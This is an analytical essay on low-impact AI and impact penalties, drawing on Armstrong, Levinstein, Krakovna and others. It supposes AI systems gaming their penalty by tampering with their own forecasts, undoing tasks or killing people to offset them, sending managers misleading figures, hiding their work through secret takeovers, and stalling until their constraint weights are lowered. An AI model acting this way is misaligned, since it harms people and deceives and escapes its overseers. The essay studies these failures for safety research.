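Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, partly because of this votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The two worlds have different leaders, but they don't think this should count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung the election.

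A state-by-state penalty would count it, along with changes in the weather and everything that follows from them. Suppose these differences give every action except the no-op a deviation of 10, which is also the most the measure can record. The task is worth 1. Lindner and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates:

- **With a high weight, the agent does nothing.** If the weight is 1, completing the task earns 1 − 10 = −9, and standing still earns 0.
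- **With a low weight, the agent can do harm.** If the weight is 0.05, every way of completing the task loses 0.5, so completing it still pays. A careful method and one that deliberately causes a hurricane carry the same penalty. The agent will choose the hurricane if that makes the task even slightly easier.

The never-turned-on baseline makes this worse. Even an idle AI gives off heat and disturbs the air, so doing nothing also has a deviation of 10. Every option then carries the same maximum penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect which option the AI chooses, whatever its weight.

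Lindner and colleagues distinguish between typical actions, such as moving, and unusual ones, such as firing a weapon. A penalty may be tolerable if it blocks only unusual actions, but an agent that can't move is useless. Coarse-graining helps with differences in the positions of particles, but it doesn't remove the chaos, because the weather can also change broad features such as a city's rainfall.

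Chaos also creates a strange incentive for an agent that expects to do many tasks. If the agent is penalized for disturbing the weather, it could build a system to control the weather now, so that its later actions no longer cause a disturbance.

### Counting only foreseeable differences

Armstrong and Levinstein answer the breakfast problem by counting only changes that someone could have predicted beforehand. If the AI has no idea how breakfast affects the voter, it gives Alice a 50% chance of winning with either apricots or biscuits, so the difference is 0. If it knows that apricots will make Alice win and biscuits will make Bob win, the difference is as large as possible. That seems right, because an AI with this knowledge is choosing the country's leader.

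Lindner and colleagues also recommended comparing probabilities this way, and in 2021 they knew of no working penalty that did so. *SafeLife 1.0* had used a related comparison, but only for testing.

This approach works better for an AI with limited foresight, which Armstrong and Levinstein mention as an advantage. If the AI can't predict the chaotic effects of its actions, its two forecasts will be close together, and only large, deliberate effects will stand out. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI that can predict more of those effects will see large differences after even ordinary actions, and will again have a reason to do nothing. Making the AI worse at prediction isn't an attractive solution, because it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

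An obvious objection is that ignorance would excuse harm. Suppose an AI releases a chemical into the water supply of a city of a million people and expects it to kill ten of them, but doesn't know which ten. Each person's risk of death rises by only 0.001 percentage points. A measure based on each person's risk separately would barely change, but one that includes total deaths would rise by ten.

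The penalty still applies if the AI is unsure whether the chemical is poisonous, provided that it reasons well. If it sees a 1% chance that the chemical will kill 1,000 people, it expects ten deaths. But a penalty based on the AI's forecasts can't include harm that it hasn't thought of at all, whichever features the designers choose.

The AI may also gain from staying ignorant. Suppose a fertiliser is equally likely to raise or lower a region's harvest by 1,000 tonnes. The expected change is 0 before any test, but after a test it would be 1,000 tonnes up or down. An AI rewarded for spreading the fertiliser would therefore do better to skip the test. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure that takes other facts into account would remove this incentive.

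### Why the gap grows with time

Armstrong and Levinstein note that the physical differences between the two worlds compound over time. Independent randomness also makes the measured gap grow, though more slowly. In the share price example, the gap's standard deviation is 14 after 100 steps, 45 after 1,000 and 141 after 10,000.

Errors in the model also build up, because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps in a row right. The agent can't correct these errors by observation, as it can for the actual world, because it never sees the baseline world.

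In the office, it is fairly easy to estimate what the receptionist would have done on the assistant's first day. Six months later, she might have resigned, the firm might have hired two more people, or customers might have given up on email, so an estimate of 60 answered emails a day is much less reliable. If the penalty counts every departure from that estimate as the assistant's impact, it will grow even when the assistant behaves just as it did on the first day. A penalty weight that suits a day-long task could then prevent the assistant from doing anything in a year-long job.

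Counting only foreseeable differences can make the penalty less sensitive to small, slow harms. Forecasts of the distant future are vague whether or not the AI acts, so the gap between the forecasts with and without its action may shrink. An AI might then prefer harms that arrive later than its model can predict. Very large effects, such as human extinction, would still show up in the forecasts because they make the future easier to predict.

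### Tampering with the estimate

An agent can lower a penalty that depends on a forecast either by having less impact or by changing the forecast. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI calculates its penalty with its own probability estimator, P′. If the AI altered P′ to always give the same prediction for both worlds, the calculated penalty would be zero whatever the AI did.

Whether the AI would want to tamper with P′ depends on how it judges the plan. If it uses its present P′ to judge a plan to alter P′ and then seize power, it predicts a world very different from the baseline, so the penalty is high. Armstrong and Levinstein give a version of this argument when they say that an AI committed to low impact should make sure its future versions are too. But if the AI tries to minimise whatever number P′ will produce in future, tampering is a very effective way to do so. An agent that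 learns from the rewards it receives may end up closer to this second kind.

Armstrong and Levinstein do not find the reassuring argument fully convincing. They warn against defining P′ as the output of a particular box, since an AI can physically modify a box. A more abstract definition may still fail if it doesn't cover how the AI processes information before it reaches P′, because the AI could change that processing instead.

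An agent might also distort the estimate without changing any code. The agent that learns about no-ops by trying them assumes that nothing changes where it hasn't tried them, so its choice of where to do nothing determines which parts of its baseline are accurate. The simple agents in the 2020 experiments couldn't plan this, but a more capable one might.

### Asking a separate AI

One response is to have a system other than the agent make the estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Its training would not reward it for anything that happens in the real world, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next. Bengio and colleagues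 want it to check other AIs' actions and block any that are too likely to cause harm. They don't propose it as an impact penalty, but such a penalty needs the same kind of forecast.

Like the oracles in Armstrong and O'Rourke's work, Scientist AI could still change the world through its answers. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no influence, for example because someone deleted it immediately. The system could also make predictions for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist. A second copy would judge whether showing people the real answer could cause harm.

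If an AI's only action is to give answers, the world in which someone deletes its answer is close to an inaction baseline. To measure the office assistant's impact, someone would have to ask Scientist AI two questions, one about the world where the assistant works and one about the world where it does nothing.

The premise of the second question must not contradict what the system already knows. If its data includes six months of emails from the assistant, the premise that the assistant has been idle for six months has a probability of zero, which brings back the problem of dividing by zero. Bengio and colleagues worry that the system could then select whichever answer serves a hidden goal. They propose that the system should detect impossible premises and refuse to answer. The firm could avoid the contradiction by asking before the assistant starts work, or by giving the system only data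 from before that day.

They would also allow the system to reject premises that are possible but extremely unlikely, especially if a wrong answer could cause harm, because calculations with tiny probabilities can be unstable and easier to exploit. This conflicts with Armstrong's random switch if the start signal almost never fails. A system that rejects any premise with a probability below one in 100,000 would reject the premise that a one-in-a-million failure kept the assistant off, but it would accept the premise if the signal failed once in 100 starts.

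## Letting the wanted effect through

An impact penalty counts the intended result of a task along with the AI's other effects. The firm bought the office assistant to answer emails, but the 100 answers it writes are also a difference from the world in which it was off. The conflict is severe when the task is large. In Armstrong's usual example, a comet or asteroid is heading for Earth, and a giant laser could destroy it if someone knew where to aim. If an AI supplies the coordinates, Earth stays inhabited instead of being ruined. That effect is so large that a penalty strong enough to stop the AI from taking over the world may also stop it from supplying the coordinates.

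Small tasks can have the same problem, because news that an AI did something can itself have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the AI may then have no action that is both useful and low-impact.

People want to limit only an AI's negative impact. Designers can't list the negative effects in advance, but they usually have a much clearer idea of the positive effect they want, so they can try to exempt it from the penalty. The more obvious option is to adjust the penalty's weight.

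### Setting the weight

In the formula U = u − μR, Armstrong and Levinstein limit the task score u but not the penalty R, so that no gain on the task can justify an unlimited impact.

Leaving R unlimited helps when the designers have set μ too low. Suppose u can't exceed 1 and μ is 0.01. If R can't exceed 1 either, even the worst catastrophe gets a penalty of only 0.01, which hardly matters. If R keeps growing with impact, the same μ still rules out every plan with an R above 100.

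Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a bounded task reward in a proof about agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five terms, including one for low impact and one for the task. If the task reward always lies between −B and B, changing from one action to another can gain at most 2B. A penalty of size c therefore outweighs any gain on the task if

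(weight on low impact) × c > (weight on the task) × 2B

With B = 1 and c = 0.01, low impact must be weighted more than 200 times as heavily as the task. If the task reward had no limit, no finite weight would be enough. But a weight above 200 also rules out the task itself if completing it has a measured impact of c or more.

Designers could instead start with a very high weight, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. News about the AI can make this dangerous, as a constructed example shows. Suppose the AI has three plans and news of any action adds 99 to the penalty.

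| Plan | Task score, u | R without news | R with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 1 | 100 |
| Dangerous | 1 | 5 | 104 |

Without news, the AI chooses the careful plan at any μ between 0.025 and 0.9, so designers who lower μ gradually will easily find a value that works. With news, the AI does nothing until μ falls to about 0.0096, and then it chooses the dangerous plan. No value of μ makes it choose the careful plan, because both plans incur the penalty for the news and the extra penalty for the dangerous one is comparatively small.

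Even where a safe range of weights exists, a single reduction can skip it. Lindner and colleagues note that a weight can play the same role as a limit on impact. In the news example, a strict limit would do better than any weight, because a limit of 102 allows the careful plan and forbids the dangerous one. But the designers would need to know the effect of the news almost exactly to choose that number.

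Turner and colleagues were more hopeful. In their gridworld that tests whether the agent pushes a crate into a corner, side effects appeared only at small weights, and they suggested that designers can seemingly lower the weight until the agent becomes effective. This is encouraging for small environments, but a gridworld has no people in it, such as journalists, and an agent that does damage there can start again.

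A capable AI might also exploit the procedure. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* compared the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If the AI expects people to keep lowering the weight, it can refuse to act until the weight is so low that its successor is effectively unrestricted. It would have a reason to do this only if it cared how well its successor did. Armstrong replied that the method he had used to stop two AIs from cooperating without communicating, or a variant of it, could prevent this.

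The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* raises the weight after harmful outcomes and lowers it after harmless ones. The paper acknowledges that this is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because the weight rises only after the catastrophe has happened.

### Exempting the AI's message

*Reduced impact AI* proposes what Armstrong calls "a very specific loophole". The AI can send a message, O, along a particular wire, and the penalty ignores the effects of that message. The designers achieve this by adding O to the conditions on both sides of the comparison. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the largest-gap measure becomes

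R = max |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

In the comet example, O is the set of coordinates. Both predictions now assume that the laser received the same coordinates, so the comet is destroyed and everyone survives in both worlds. The rescue therefore adds nothing to the measured impact. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, the copying happens only in the world where it was turned on, so it counts in full.

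For this to work, the message must be possible even when the AI is off. Armstrong connects the wire to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations produce a message if the AI doesn't start. The gas will almost never produce a sensible message, but the calculation only requires that the probability be above zero.

But someone who saw the correct coordinates arrive would not believe that a gas had produced them. A more likely explanation is that the AI had started in some other way, perhaps because of a stray cosmic ray, which would put the AI back into the comparison world. Daniel Dewey pointed out this problem to Armstrong, who then specified that the message in the ¬X world comes from the gas and not from any other process.

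A reader doubted that this was enough. The gas has about one chance in 10²⁴¹ of producing a particular 100-byte message, and almost any other explanation is more likely. The AI might conclude that aliens had controlled the gas as a prank, or that it was living in a simulation containing only its immediate surroundings. It might then see no reason to protect the rest of the world. Short messages reduce this problem, since the gas has about one chance in a million of producing coordinates that are only 20 bits long. The reader suggested going further and asking for one bit at a time.

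The exemption does not make the message itself safe. Another reader noted that the AI could aim the laser so that it only shrinks the comet and diverts it towards a city. This damage would result from the coordinates, so it would be exempt from the penalty. A longer message could also contain hidden instructions or persuade its readers to do something harmful. Armstrong accepted that people would need other precautions for the message, which he described as the only unsafe part of the system. He also considered applying a reduced penalty to the message's effects instead of exempting them completely.

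This may be a reasonable trade for a pair of coordinates, but it is a poor one for the office assistant. Its job is to send free text to customers, so exempting its emails would exempt nearly everything it does.

One reader asked how the design improved on locking the AI in a box with a single wire. Armstrong agreed that, for the moment, it differed little from a really well-boxed AI. Another commenter thought the difference would grow with the AI's abilities, because a cleverer AI is better at getting out of a box but also better at having a low impact if that is its goal.

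### Exempting a successful result

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider exempting a result instead of a message. Suppose people want advice about the stock market. They put a substitute in the box with the AI, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selector, and the substitute gives the advice if the AI doesn't start. A sensible message is then not evidence that the AI ran. But the AI can minimise its impact by imitating the substitute perfectly, which makes its advice no better than the substitute's.

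Imitation may be useful if the substitute is a capable person. Commenting on Armstrong's *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015), Paul Christiano suggested that the most natural approach would be to aim for imitation directly. The AI and a human would each produce an output, and the AI would try to make an evaluator unable to tell the two apart.

To get better advice than the substitute's, the designers add a later announcement of success, A, to the conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 stocks. The AI recommends one of them, or a random selector does so if the AI is off. People later announce whether the recommended stock outperformed all the others. The selector has one chance in 1,000 of picking the winner, so

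P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000

The penalty compares P(V_w | X, A) with P(V_w | ¬X, A), so a world in which the AI picked the winning stock has to resemble one in which the selector got lucky. The investors' profit appears in both worlds and adds nothing to the penalty, but an AI takeover would appear only in the first and would be penalized.

Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it takes a result that people could have reached by luck and makes it likely. At best, it raises the chance of success from 1/1000 to 1, which is equivalent to choosing the best of 1,000 options. That is valuable for picking stocks, but it would not produce a cancer cure that no substitute could have found by luck.

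They want P(A | ¬X) not to be too low, so that the comparison world is an ordinary one. A very unlikely success causes the same problem as a start signal that almost never fails. If success required one-in-a-billion luck, and there were a one-in-a-million chance that somebody had rigged the result, the comparison world would probably contain a fraudster. The AI could then commit a similar fraud, and it would not count as an impact.

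The designers condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it would be very dangerous to tell the AI to make the announcement happen, since it could do so without making anyone rich. They consider the announcement a safe sign of success in a world without the AI, because people there would have no reason to make it unless the investment had paid off. The penalty is supposed to keep the actual world close to that one, so the argument depends on the penalty applying if the AI fakes or forces the announcement.

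The formula also misses any impact in worlds where the announcement doesn't occur, because it compares only worlds where it does. Suppose a plan picks the winning stock half the time and causes a financial crisis the other half. The worlds with a successful pick look normal, so the penalty is close to zero. Designers could fix this by also comparing the worlds where the announcement doesn't occur.

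### Two AIs and an asteroid laser

Armstrong and Levinstein's other proposal gets a large effect from two AIs that each expect to have a small one. The laser needs x and y coordinates to hit the asteroid. One AI supplies x, the other supplies y, and each has its own start signal. Armstrong's indifference technique makes the x-AI ignore everything that happens if the y-AI is on. If the y-AI is off, the x-AI's goal is to output the correct coordinate and have a low impact. The y-AI is designed the same way with respect to the x-AI.

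On paper, this works as follows:

1. The x-AI considers only the worlds in which the y-AI is off.
2. In those worlds, the laser has no correct y-coordinate, so it will miss whatever the x-AI does.
3. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore has almost no impact, and it completes the x-AI's task.
4. The y-AI gives the correct y-coordinate for the same reason.
5. In reality both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

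If each start signal fails one time in 1,000, both AIs run about 99.8% of the time. The penalty still discourages each AI from escaping or hiding something dangerous in its coordinate, as long as the effects would also show up if the other AI were off.

Most tasks don't divide as neatly as a pair of coordinates, but even a yes-or-no question can be split between two AIs. The designers choose an unimportant second question that AIs can answer and people can't, and that is equally likely to have either answer. The first AI reports only whether the two questions have the same answer, and the second AI answers only the unimportant question. Neither output alone helps answer the important question, but together they give the answer.

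The weak point is the imagined world in which the other AI is off. With an asteroid on its way, people would try hard to get the y-coordinate from somewhere else. If they succeeded, the correct x-coordinate would save the planet even without the y-AI, so the x-AI would have a reason to withhold it.

If they would fail, the x-AI is planning for a world that an asteroid is about to devastate. Any harm that the asteroid would wipe out adds little to its penalty. For example, it could buy more computers with money from a fraud that won't collapse until after the asteroid arrives, when no victims would be left. But because the y-AI is actually on, the asteroid misses and the fraud collapses as usual.

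The scheme also fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and notice each other. The x-AI would have to act as if the y-AI were off while watching it work. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the x-AI to invent complicated explanations for what it sees, and they think it probably wouldn't keep aiming the laser as a low-impact AI should.

Instead of sending the coordinate itself, the x-AI could build a robot that sends it if the y-AI is off and does something else if the y-AI is on. The y-AI will almost certainly be on, but the x-AI is indifferent to what happens in that case, so nothing discourages it from building a robot that would be catastrophic then. Armstrong and Levinstein give the extreme example of a rule under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on, which satisfies the low-impact condition perfectly.

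The rule looks artificial, but it is hard to define what makes it so. Armstrong and Levinstein compare this difficulty to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't show which word to use when predicting the color of emeralds first seen later.

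In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015), Armstrong tried to exclude such rules. The AI has to write the robot's goals in terms of events whose definitions don't depend on whether the other AI is on. "Nuclear war" is allowed, but "nuclear war if and only if the other AI is on" is not. He also limited how far turning on the other AI may change the probability of any event used in the goals:

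1/100 ≤ P(event | other AI on) / P(event | other AI off) ≤ 100

A robot is far more than 100 times as likely to see another robot wandering around if the other AI is on. The goals therefore can't refer to such a sighting, so the robot has no reason to change its behaviour when it sees another one. He assumes that aiming the laser correctly cuts the chance of an asteroid strike by a factor of about 10, which is within the limit of 100.

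A commenter objected that a factor of 100 isn't safe for something like nuclear war, since it would let a 0.1% risk rise to 10%. A fix suggested in the same discussion lowers the limit to a factor of 2 and brings back the exemption for successful results, by conditioning on an announcement a week later that the asteroid has missed. Armstrong wasn't sure the overall idea was sound, but he expected some of its failures to be harmless, with the AI doing little or nothing.

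In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection, about what counts as the "correct" coordinate. If people have a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the calculation to a safe AI that only solves mathematical problems, so they don't need two low-impact AIs. If they want the AI to work out the physics itself, a coordinate could be "correct" because of a mechanism nobody intended. Suppose the designers define the correct x-coordinate as the one that leads to the asteroid's destruction when combined with the right y-coordinate. A number that makes the laser's control software malfunction and launch missiles at the asteroid would meet that definition. The penalty could miss this danger, because the software might not malfunction when the y-AI is off.

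Kosoy describes a real choice, though it leaves out the case where people know enough physics to check a proposed coordinate but not enough to find it quickly. The scheme is most useful in that case, and checking the coordinate would also give some protection against malfunctions.

### The pink-car problem

Many tasks have no single message or announcement to exempt. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, talk about it and perhaps enjoy it. Nobody wants the AI to prevent this by interfering with people's eyesight. The designers could exempt everything that happens because the cars are pink, but the AI might use paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves. If the machines keep copying themselves after the cars are finished, that also looks like a consequence of the painting.

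For tasks with a clear goal state, Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to identify the consequences of reaching the goal. In the paint example, if the graph treats the car's colour and the contents of the paint as separate causes, designers could exempt people's surprise, which follows from the colour, and penalise the copying, which follows from the contents. If the graph contains only one cause, "the AI paints the car", both effects follow from it.

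Some harmful effects do follow from the goal itself. If the pink cars startle drivers into crashing, the colour caused the crashes, just as it caused people to talk about their cars. Separating these effects requires judging which are acceptable, and low impact was meant to avoid that judgement.

Yudkowsky considers a rule that doesn't depend on values, which is to exempt the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. Almost every way of painting a car pink leads people to notice it, but very few lead to self-copying machines, so the rule would exempt only the noticing. But it might give the wrong result for an AI that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. If most ways of doing so released some radioactivity, the rule would exempt a typical release, even though people would want the AI to prevent as much of it as possible.

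If no such rule exists, people could still write a short list of allowed consequences for each task. For a cancer cure, the list could include patients noticing that they feel better, hospitals losing income and the population growing. The AI would minimise its other effects, or show its operators the largest ones before acting. This seems workable for tasks whose main effects people can foresee, provided the AI has no incentive to influence the list.

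## How the penalty comes to reward undoing the task

If the penalty counts the intended effect of a task, an agent may score highest by completing the task and then undoing it, which is a harmful form of offsetting. The agent receives the reward for the task once, but it receives the penalty at every time step while the actual world differs from the baseline. Once it has the reward, leaving the task done only lowers its score.

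Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to what designers leave out of the reward. Designers usually reward a state that signals completion, such as a vase being off a conveyor belt. They want the vase off the belt because it would otherwise break, but they seldom add a reward for the vase staying whole. In all but the simplest tasks, designers can't assign a reward to every consequence. A consequence without a reward is worth nothing to the agent, yet the penalty still counts it as a difference from the baseline. Krakovna, posting as Vika, calls consequences that are part of the objective, such as the vase staying whole, "task effects".

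A penalty that isn't applied step by step can also reward undoing the task. Suppose that in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, u depends only on whether the AI ever made a paperclip, and R compares the two worlds a year later. The AI can then lower R by destroying the paperclip within the year. Armstrong's design with the master and the disciple avoids this only because a bomb destroys the paperclip anyway. He added a note clarifying this to *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, and left getting useful work out of the AI as the next step.

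### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues show the problem in a gridworld where a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. Lifting the vase off the belt earns the agent 50 points, each episode has 20 steps, and moving doesn't reduce the reward. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone. But in the inaction baseline nobody touches the vase, so it breaks. An intact vase is therefore a difference from the baseline, which the agent can remove by putting the vase back on the belt. The never-turned-on baseline has the same effect, because the vase would also break if nobody had switched the agent on.

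We can work out the agent's choice by adding some invented timings. The agent can lift the vase at step 2. In the baseline, the vase breaks at step 5. Each step at which the two worlds differ costs the agent c points. It has three plans:

- **Lift the vase and leave it.** The worlds differ from step 2 to step 20, which is 19 steps. The agent earns 50 − 19c.
- **Lift the vase and put it back at step 4.** The vase still has three steps to travel, so it breaks at step 7. The worlds differ from step 2 to step 6, which is 5 steps, and after that the vase is broken in both. The agent earns 50 − 5c.
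- **Do nothing.** The worlds never differ, and the agent earns 0.

| Plan | Total | c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift and leave | 50 − 19c | 31 | −45 | −178 |
| Lift and put back | 50 − 5c | 45 | 25 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Putting the vase back is best for any penalty weight c between 0 and 10. Above 10, five steps of penalty outweigh the reward, so the agent does nothing. No positive c makes the wanted behaviour best, because it earns the same reward as putting the vase back and incurs 14 more steps of penalty. The problem can also be easy to miss, because at c = 1 the agent collects its full reward in every episode, and only someone who looks at the vase will notice it.

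The incentive to put the vase back grows the longer the agent runs. In an episode of 100 steps, the penalty for leaving the vase off the belt is 99c, while the penalty for putting it back is still 5c. For an agent that runs forever and discounts each future step by 1%, the penalties are about 100c and 4.9c, counted from the moment it lifts the vase. *Conservative Agency* and later work therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this stepwise baseline partly to avoid penalizing the effects of one action several times.

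This example makes several simplifications:

- **Only the vase counts.** A measure that included the agent's own position would add a cost to both plans that involve moving.
- **The agent collects the reward only once.** If it got 50 points every time it lifted the vase, it might keep putting the vase back just to lift it again.
- **The agent lifts the vase at step 2.** Waiting until step 4 would reduce the cost of both plans, but putting the vase back would still be cheaper.
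- **Every difference costs the same.** A real deviation measure might give a lower penalty for a vase in the wrong place than for a vase that is whole when it should be broken. Putting it back still pays if this saves more in later penalties than it adds in the meantime.

### Curing cancer while keeping the death rate constant

The agent puts the vase back by reversing exactly what it did. A more capable agent might leave the task done and restore only the quantities used to measure deviation.

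Suppose an AI gets a reward for curing cancer and a penalty for changing the number of people who die each day. In a country where 1,000 people die each day, 200 of them from cancer, the cure reduces daily deaths to 800, a difference of 200. The AI can bring that difference back to zero by killing 200 other people a day, and it keeps its reward because cancer remains cured.

This assumes that the measure tracks the total number of deaths and penalises a fall as well as a rise. It also assumes that the AI can kill on this scale without creating other differences that carry a larger penalty, such as public panic and police investigations.

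If the measure instead records whether each individual is alive, killing 200 strangers would add 200 differences to the 200 that the cure has already made. The AI could lower its penalty by killing the cured patients at about the time that cancer would have killed them, which is equivalent to putting the vase back on the belt. A measure that counted only losses would give the AI no reason to kill either group, as long as the designers classed each survivor as a gain.

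An AI can also offset a change in probability. In Armstrong and Levinstein's asteroid example, people want to make a collision much less likely. After helping to destroy the asteroid, an AI could restore the original probability of a collision by steering another asteroid towards Earth. This requires that the AI can move asteroids and that the impact measure tracks the chance of any collision rather than the path of the first asteroid. Similarly, if people use an AI to make a dangerous technology less likely, the AI could cancel its success by helping someone else build the technology.

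### Holding people and the weather to their default course

Completing a task also changes what people do next. Suppose an AI's programmers would have spent the week looking for a fault if the AI had done nothing. Because it finished the task, they publish the result and go on holiday instead. The AI could reduce this difference by altering their minds so that they act as they would have in the baseline.

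That would require an AI that can predict what particular people would have done in a world that never existed, and can control them precisely. It would also require a measure that gives more weight to what people do than to what happens in their brains, because otherwise the alterations themselves would carry a large penalty.

In a milder version, the AI only has to persuade someone. Suppose the firm would have hired a second receptionist if it had never turned on its office assistant. The assistant could send the manager misleading figures about the workload until she hires one. The firm would then be paying for someone it doesn't need, but its staff would match the baseline.

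The weather gives an AI a similar incentive on a much larger scale. Because weather is chaotic, it would diverge between the world with the AI and the world without it. An AI that could control the weather might try to force it back to the course it would have taken in the world without the AI. If the measure covers matter everywhere, the AI might even spread machinery across other galaxies to keep everything there close to its expected baseline state. A small task such as painting a car could then lead to an enormous project to cancel its side effects.

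Several things would have to be true for this to pay:

- **The measure covers the weather, or matter in general.** A short list of features, such as the firm's accounts and databases, would give the AI no reason to control storms.
- **Partial corrections lower the penalty.** If any difference at all gives the maximum penalty, halving the difference saves nothing.
- **The machinery has less impact than the drift it prevents.** If the drift would cost 10 points a day and the machinery costs 2, the AI saves 8 points a day.
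- **The AI can forecast the baseline weather.** It can't hold the weather to a course that it doesn't know.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest counting only foreseeable differences, which would remove the incentive for an AI that can't predict how its movements affect the weather. But an AI that can control the weather may also be able to make those predictions.

These examples show that it is risky to judge a penalty by how a weak agent behaves. An agent that can't alter minds or steer storms may appear careful because it can't offset such effects. If it later gains these abilities, the same penalty can lead it to use them.

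### Hiding that the task was done

People can react only to what they know about, so an agent can also reduce its impact by concealing its work. In the earlier example of painting cars pink, it could interfere with people's eyesight. The cars would stay pink, and the agent would keep its reward.

Taylor et al. (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of an AI that builds a house for its operator. Living there could affect the operator's career and the local economy for years. They consider measuring these effects by the earth mover's distance between predicted futures, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one prediction into the other. The AI might get a lower penalty by building the house and then preventing the operator from entering it. Taylor et al. expect this problem to be especially serious for large goals such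 as curing cancer. They also imagine an AI that uses all its resources to stop bystanders from noticing it during its daily tasks.

Readers of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* raised the same concern about its paperclip maker, the disciple. A commenter called CCC noted that one piece of useful information could survive the explosion, which was whether the disciple had built a paperclip. A success might encourage more AI research, which would change the future. To avoid this, the disciple might destroy or subvert any sensors, or wait until a few seconds before the explosion to make one paperclip. CCC considered this a fairly harmless failure.

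Another commenter made the problem more serious by pointing out that people build an AI to affect the future, so any useful result is likely to have a high impact. A careful AI might refuse to produce one. But it might also make the paperclip it was asked to make, then quietly take over the universe to ensure that nobody ever found out.

Suppose the task is worth 1, and the penalty is 3 if people learn about the paperclip but only 0.8 if the AI takes over and hides it. The AI then earns −2 for working openly, 0.2 for the cover-up and 0 for doing nothing. As with the vase, changing the penalty's weight doesn't make the wanted behaviour best. If both penalties are multiplied by more than 1.25, the AI does best by doing nothing, and with a smaller multiplier it does best by covering up. Cutting the penalties to less than a third of their size makes working openly better than doing nothing, but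 the cover-up still earns more.

Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on which worlds the AI can tell apart, whether or not people can detect the difference. His formula adds up the differences between the probabilities of future worlds with and without the disciple. If a takeover is certain to succeed, the world it produces has a probability of 1 if the disciple is turned on and 0 if it isn't. The reverse is true of the undisturbed world. The differences add up to 2 whether the takeover is secret or obvious, so secrecy doesn't lower the penalty. And if the AI couldn't tell these worlds apart, it couldn't plan a takeover.

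The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that "a secret takeover" describes a huge number of detailed futures and that the AI can't predict exactly which one will occur. A sensible measure should give a smaller result when the two predictions are more alike, and a secret takeover seems more like no takeover than an obvious one does. A third participant answered that a secret takeover would still have far more impact than an unseen paperclip, because the AI can't hide the takeover from itself.

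Armstrong's reply works for a measure that adds up probability differences between futures the AI can tell apart, as long as nobody sees the paperclip. He had specified that people would not observe the AI and were very unlikely to detect the paperclip, so the AI would have almost nothing to cover up. If people do see the paperclip, the AI can also tell the resulting future apart from the undisturbed one. Working openly could then incur the same maximum penalty as a takeover, and the penalty would no longer favour the safer plan.

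The reply is weaker for the coarse-grained features that Armstrong and Levinstein later proposed. A secret takeover could leave share prices and other features closer to the baseline than an obvious one would. They argue that an AI would disturb some of the features before it gained so much power. But locking one person out of a house takes very little power, so this argument doesn't cover ordinary concealment.

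Concealment can also make an AI harder to study. Another reader expected a smart AI in Armstrong's box to destroy itself in a way that kept people from learning anything from its remains. A reply called this a plus. That may be true in an experiment meant to leave no trace, but if an office assistant deleted its own records to reduce its impact, the firm would have a harder time investigating its mistakes.

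### Undoing changes that people rely on

A baseline set when the agent starts doesn't adjust for later changes, even those people have come to depend on. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent might have made a large change before it began trying to limit its impact, or because some other incentive outweighed the penalty. In either case, the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to reverse the change as far as possible. They warn that reversing it can cause severe harm if people have since made decisions based on it.

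Suppose the office assistant sets up an online booking page in January, and by July 500 customers have used it to make appointments. If the assistant had done nothing, 100 of them would have booked by phone and the other 400 wouldn't have booked at all. A simple measure could count the customers who have an appointment in one world but not in the other:

- With the booking page in place, 500 customers have appointments, compared with 100 in the baseline. The difference is 400.
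- If the assistant deletes the page and all the bookings, nobody has an appointment. The difference is only 100.

The deletion leaves 500 people without appointments but cuts the measured impact by three-quarters. The measure counts the harm to the 100 customers who would have booked anyway. For the other 400, losing an appointment counts as an improvement, because they would not have had one in the baseline.

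A more detailed measure could include the customers' disappointment and the time they spend making new arrangements. That would make the deletion less attractive, but might not prevent it. If the disruption adds 3,000 points to the penalty once and the deletion saves 300 points every day, the deletion lowers the assistant's total penalty after 10 days. An agent that expects to run for years therefore has a reason to accept a very disruptive reversal.

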